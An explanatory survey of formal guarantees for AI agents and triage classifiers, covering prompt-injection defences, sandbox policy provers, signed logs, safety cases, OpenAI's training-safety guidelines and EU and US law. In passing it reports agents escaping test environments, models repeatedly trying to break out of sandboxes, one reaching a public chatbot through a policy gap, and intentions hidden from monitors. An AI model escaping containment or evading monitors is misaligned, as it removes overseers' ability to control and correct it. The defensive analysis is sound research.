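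Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that passes labels on at every step of a computation. They proved non-interference for every program in the language, except for what someone can learn from whether a program finishes, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks. Programs can use an explicit command to treat chosen untrusted data as trusted. An auditor can easily find these exceptions, but the theorem doesn't show whether they were wise.

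### Checking the plan and the agent's authority

CaMeL applies its policies one tool call at a time. If the hospital requires a doctor's approval before any record leaves, CaMeL detects a missing approval only when it reaches the sending step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker to examine the whole plan before any tool runs. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns that path so the planning model can repair the plan. The checker also handles requirements about the future, such as a rule that the agent must eventually close every request it opens. It allows loops to repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

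An agent that keeps learning may write programs that its developers never anticipated. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, fix a limit on its authority and check the effect of each proposed action against it. They prove that

P( the agent ever exceeds its authority ) ≤ δ_checker + δ_code + δ_hash

Here δ_checker is the chance that the checker ever underestimates an action's effects, δ_code is the chance that the agent bypasses the enforcing program, and δ_hash is the chance that someone replaces the rules without changing their cryptographic fingerprint. The bound holds whatever the agent learns, as long as the learned parts can't modify the rules or the checker.

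Qin and colleagues acknowledge that building a reliable checker for arbitrary commands is an unsolved problem. In a test with 32 disguised attacks, a filter based on names and stated intentions let 75% through. A checker that followed each program as it ran let none through, though a new disguise could still fool it.

### Proving what a policy allows

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes software that runs agents in a sandbox (a restricted environment) and checks their network requests against a policy. The software includes a policy prover, which either establishes that the permissions stay within a boundary or gives a concrete action that exceeds it. According to *Policy Prover*, a third-party guide, the prover uses Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy logical constraints.

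Suppose the hospital's policy has two rules, and it blocks any request that neither rule allows:

1. The agent may read from the records server.
2. The agent may write to any server on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

The boundary is that the agent may write only to the hospital's mail server. The solver looks for a request r that satisfies

allowed(r) and write(r) and server(r) ≠ mail server

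The solver finds a write to an outside server on port 443. The hospital then limits rule 2 to the mail server and runs the solver again. A request that exceeds the boundary must be a write to a server other than the mail server. Rule 1 doesn't allow writes, and rule 2 now allows requests only to the mail server. The constraints therefore contradict each other, which proves that the policy allows no request that exceeds the boundary.

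Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a similar tool, also based on Z3, for policies that AI agents write. Google warns that an agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests too closely and fails on other requests.

The proof doesn't cover where Mrs Shah's records end up. The mail server can forward a message anywhere, so an allowed write could still deliver the records to the attacker. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists effects hidden behind an otherwise valid request as an open problem. So the hospital also needs a rule about recipients that applies when the agent composes the email.

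### The program that enforces the policy

A proof about a policy shows what would happen if a program enforced the policy exactly. If that program parses a server's name incorrectly, it may let a forbidden request through even though the proof is correct. Ruling out such errors requires a separate proof about the program, like those for verified software.

CaMeL can leak information through code that its policies don't cover. Its interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't track that dependence. Garby and colleagues point out that repeated attempts could therefore reveal the whole secret, one bit at a time.

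OpenShell enforces its rules outside the agent's own process, so the model's output can't switch them off. It also keeps the real passwords and access keys out of the sandbox and adds them only after a request passes the checks. These protections assume the agent has no other way out. In 2026, developers found that agents had reached real outside systems from test environments the developers had assumed were isolated.

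### Signed logs and delegated credentials

After an incident, the hospital needs to know what the agent did and who authorised it. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026), OpenShell logs the destination, port and calling program of every attempted connection, and whether the policy allowed it. A log is more useful as evidence if nobody can secretly change it.

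One way to make a log tamper-evident is to link its entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of each entry also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = hash( hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ )

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an auditor who has kept a recent fingerprint will notice. Digital signatures show which key signed each entry. However, someone who controls the signing key can write a false entry, and can rewrite the whole log undetected if no outsider has kept a fingerprint. The log also leaves out anything the agent did by a route the logging program doesn't monitor.

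A delegated credential is a signed statement that gives a program limited authority. For example, a doctor might sign one that allows an agent to send Mrs Shah's letter to Dr Lee's practice until 6 pm. The records server checks the doctor's signature on the credential, the agent's signature on the request, and that the request is within the limits. If all three checks pass and nobody has stolen a key, the doctor's key was used to authorise this kind of action and the agent's key was used to request it.

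The narrower the credential, the more this proves. If it had allowed the agent to "manage my email and patient records", the attacker's request would also have counted as authorised. Even the narrow credential doesn't show that the doctor read it carefully before signing, or that she would have approved the letter's contents. If the letter contains the attacker's false dose, every signature is still valid, and someone with medical knowledge has to work out whether the dose harmed Mrs Shah.

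## Guarantees as evidence in audits, safety cases and law, from 2024

Even when every proof and signature is valid, a hospital manager still has to decide whether to buy the agent, and a regulator has to decide whether the vendor has met its duties. If a patient is injured, a court may have to decide whether the vendor and the hospital took enough care. A guarantee rarely settles any of these questions alone. If the triage classifier sends a heart attack patient back to the waiting room, the 5% limit may still hold, because it allows for some missed patients. The guarantee also doesn't show that a 5% limit was acceptable.

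### Where a theorem enters a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. A developer specifies which outcomes are unacceptable, argues that no subsystem is likely to cause them, and then argues the same about interactions between subsystems. A diagram shows which claims support which. The developer can also give each claim a probability and combine these to estimate the overall risk.

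A small safety case for the triage classifier might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict of two senior doctors is the right definition of "urgent" | Judgement, based on a review of past cases | 95% |
| New patients are exchangeable with the 199 calibration patients | Judgement, based on recent records | 90% |
| The classifier at the front desk is the one the hospital calibrated | A matching fingerprint of its weights and threshold | 99% |
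| If those three claims hold, it misses at most 5% of urgent patients on average | Theorem | 100% |
| Missing 5% is acceptable | Judgement, since nurses recheck everyone who is waiting | – |

The doubts about the first three claims add up to 16%, so by the union bound the hospital can be at least 84% confident that all three hold. If any of them is false, nothing in the argument limits the miss rate. The most cautious estimate of the average miss rate is therefore 84% × 5% + 16%, or about 20%. To bring it down to 6%, the hospital would have to reduce its total doubt to about 1%. Better evidence that patients haven't changed would help far more than a stronger theorem.

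Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It still wants a safety case to be a clear argument that others can check, ideally ending in an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. As the example shows, such a bound can depend mostly on people's estimates even when one step of the argument is a theorem.

### The dependability view

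Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" to mean a rationally justified claim that failures will stay below some limit. They distinguish two ways of seeking it. In the dependability view, which comes from industries such as aviation, engineers must understand almost completely how a critical system works and what could go wrong. In the trustworthiness view, the way developers trained, tested and analysed a learned component can provide some assurance about the component itself.

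Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both but lean towards dependability. They consider testing alone insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they add that formal methods can verify small networks but not the large ones of interest, which also lack formal specifications. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

Automatic emergency braking in a self-driving car is one example of a guard, a simple component that can override a complicated learned one. A simple radar and a few equations of motion are enough to justify strong confidence in it under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

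A guard this simple can brake harshly or unnecessarily, and could cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore add an intermediate system between the guard and the car's main system. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, an intermediate system that detects only an unknown obstruction could change lanes early, so that the emergency brake isn't needed. The intermediate system can use machine learning, because its task is to reduce how often the car needs the brake.

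The hospital could add a guard that labels every patient with a blood oxygen level below 90% urgent, whatever the classifier's score. Anyone can verify such a rule by reading it. However, it does nothing for a heart attack patient whose oxygen level is normal, and it depends on the sensor being right. More capable guards also depend on their inputs. For example, a guard that checks a car's planned movements needs an accurate picture of the road, which usually comes from machine learning. Different sensors and models may fail on different occasions, but Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is hard to show how much this helps in a particular system.

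Guards are even harder to write for a general-purpose language model, because its developer doesn't know all its uses and so can't list the hazards. Accidents can also happen when every component does what its designers specified. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who examined a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and found hazards in how it interacted with people and institutions. A guard on the model's output might not catch these hazards.

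### The case for measured performance

Requiring near-complete understanding of a model can also lead to deaths if the alternative is worse. Suppose long experience shows that the hospital's nurses miss 8% of urgent patients, and a classifier misses 4% of 2,000 new urgent patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the hospital can be 95% confident that the classifier's true miss rate is at most 6.7%. If the hospital rejected the classifier because nobody understands how it works, it would probably miss more urgent patients. Regulators also approve medicines based on trial results, sometimes without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

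Measurement also doesn't require a formal specification. It works best for errors that are fairly common and someone can correct later. By the 3/n rule, it is impractical for very rare failures, and an average gives no protection against an attacker. Guards are most valuable against rare failures and attacks, provided the dangerous outcome is simple enough to define.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

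After several incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments, OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

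The technical part has three layers. The first is alignment training, in which developers remove training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The second is containment in sandboxes that OpenAI's models repeatedly try to break out of. The third is monitoring, which raises alerts and pauses a run if nobody responds in time.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also have someone from another team look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

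OpenAI presents all this as best practice. Some parts could nevertheless have guarantees of the kinds described earlier:

- **Records.** OpenAI wants to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. A hash-linked log would make changes to older entries detectable if an outsider holds a recent fingerprint.
- **Automatic pauses.** "Pause the run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within ten minutes" is a precise rule, so engineers could prove that a program follows it.
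- **Network limits.** A solver could prove that a policy permits no connection to the internet, but only for the routes the policy covers. Shortly before OpenAI published the guidelines, one of its agents had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's restrictions.
- **Monitoring.** If a monitor catches all of 300 independent examples of misbehaviour, OpenAI can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of similar cases. Nothing follows about misbehaviour of a new kind.

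The central claim, that the trained model won't pursue harmful aims, has no accepted specification, so no theorem establishes it. Dissents and vetoes may expose a weak argument, but they can't prove the claim.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the list a big improvement but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, about the reliance on enumerating risks, since a list leaves out risks nobody thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

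By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection meant to limit the harm when one of them fails, and says that frontier training should have no live internet access. These layers resemble the layered defence that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. But OpenAI's monitoring works less well if a model's intentions don't appear in its reasoning, while an emergency brake doesn't depend on what the main system reveals.

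### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use and test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws cover.

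A limit of 5% on missed patients would suit a requirement for probabilistic thresholds well, and a provider could include the proof in its technical documentation. But the Act doesn't define an "appropriate" level with a number, and it doesn't treat a theorem as proof of compliance. Instead, regulators presume that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, to the extent that those standards cover the requirement.

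The Act's duty to mark generated content began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for some systems already on the market. Providers must mark output in a machine-readable way that makes it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The qualification matters because no watermark can survive every capable editor. The article sets no maximum rate of false accusations, so a provider can't show compliance just by proving a bound on that rate.

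California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both SB 53 and the AI Act. Neither law requires a provable guarantee or makes one sufficient evidence of compliance.

Other American measures address who checks AI systems and their developers. Illinois SB 315 deals with independent audits of AI developers. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits, while AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, which courts cannot enforce. *The AI policy window is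 open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, and for state laws until Congress passes those rules.

An auditor could use a theorem to settle one step of an argument but would still have to judge the rest, as in the safety case above. Szyller points out that policymakers write rules assuming that someone can test for compliance, and that regulators want claims they can verify without relying on a company's self-assessment. For a requirement such as "robust", there may not yet be a test or proof that covers the word's ordinary meaning, in which case an auditor would lack the evidence to confirm compliance.

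### How a valid certificate can mislead

A vendor can mislead a buyer without making a false statement. Suppose it proves that errors of up to 0.3 degrees in a patient's temperature don't change the label its classifier gives her, then advertises the classifier as "mathematically verified". The buyer may take this to mean that the labels are right. Some certificates, such as those for ISO 42001, one of the standards behind OpenAI's framework, cover how an organisation manages AI, so they don't establish any model's error rate.

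The vendor can also choose which result to show. A test with 95% confidence passes an unacceptable classifier up to 5% of the time. If a vendor tries ten unacceptable classifiers on separate sets of patients, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40%. If the buyer sees only that result, the stated confidence is misleading even though the calculation is correct.

The exchangeability assumption can also fail after the sale. The hospital can't test it directly, but it can check whether the miss rate has risen. Suppose that every three months doctors review 200 randomly chosen patients whom they judged urgent, and the hospital withdraws the 5% claim if the classifier missed 16 or more. The chance that a review leads to withdrawal is about 4% if the true miss rate is still 5%, and 86% if that rate has doubled to 10%.

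Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes conditions for relying responsibly on a system that nobody fully understands. They include stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a responsible person, visible unknowns and upkeep as the system changes. Applied to the triage classifier, they suggest disclosures like these:

| Disclosure | For the triage classifier | Mistake it helps prevent |
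|---|---|---|
| Property and range of cases | Misses at most 5% of urgent patients on average, with no separate limit for children | Reading an average as a promise to each patient |
| System analysed | Fingerprint of the weights and threshold | Applying the figure to a later version |
| Assumptions | New patients resemble those from last spring | Using the figure at a different hospital |
| Tests run | Every attempt, including failed ones | Trusting a lucky result |
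| Known gaps | Typing errors and deliberate manipulation | Taking "verified" to mean "safe" |
| Upkeep | A named manager reviews 200 cases every three months | Relying on a figure that no longer holds |

Dykstra also suggests measuring invalidation latency, which for the hospital would be the time between an assumption failing and the hospital withdrawing the claim. With a review every three months, the latency can be three months or longer. If the hospital sees 1,000 urgent patients in that time and the miss rate has risen from 5% to 10%, the classifier misses about 50 more of them while the certificate still lists the old rate.
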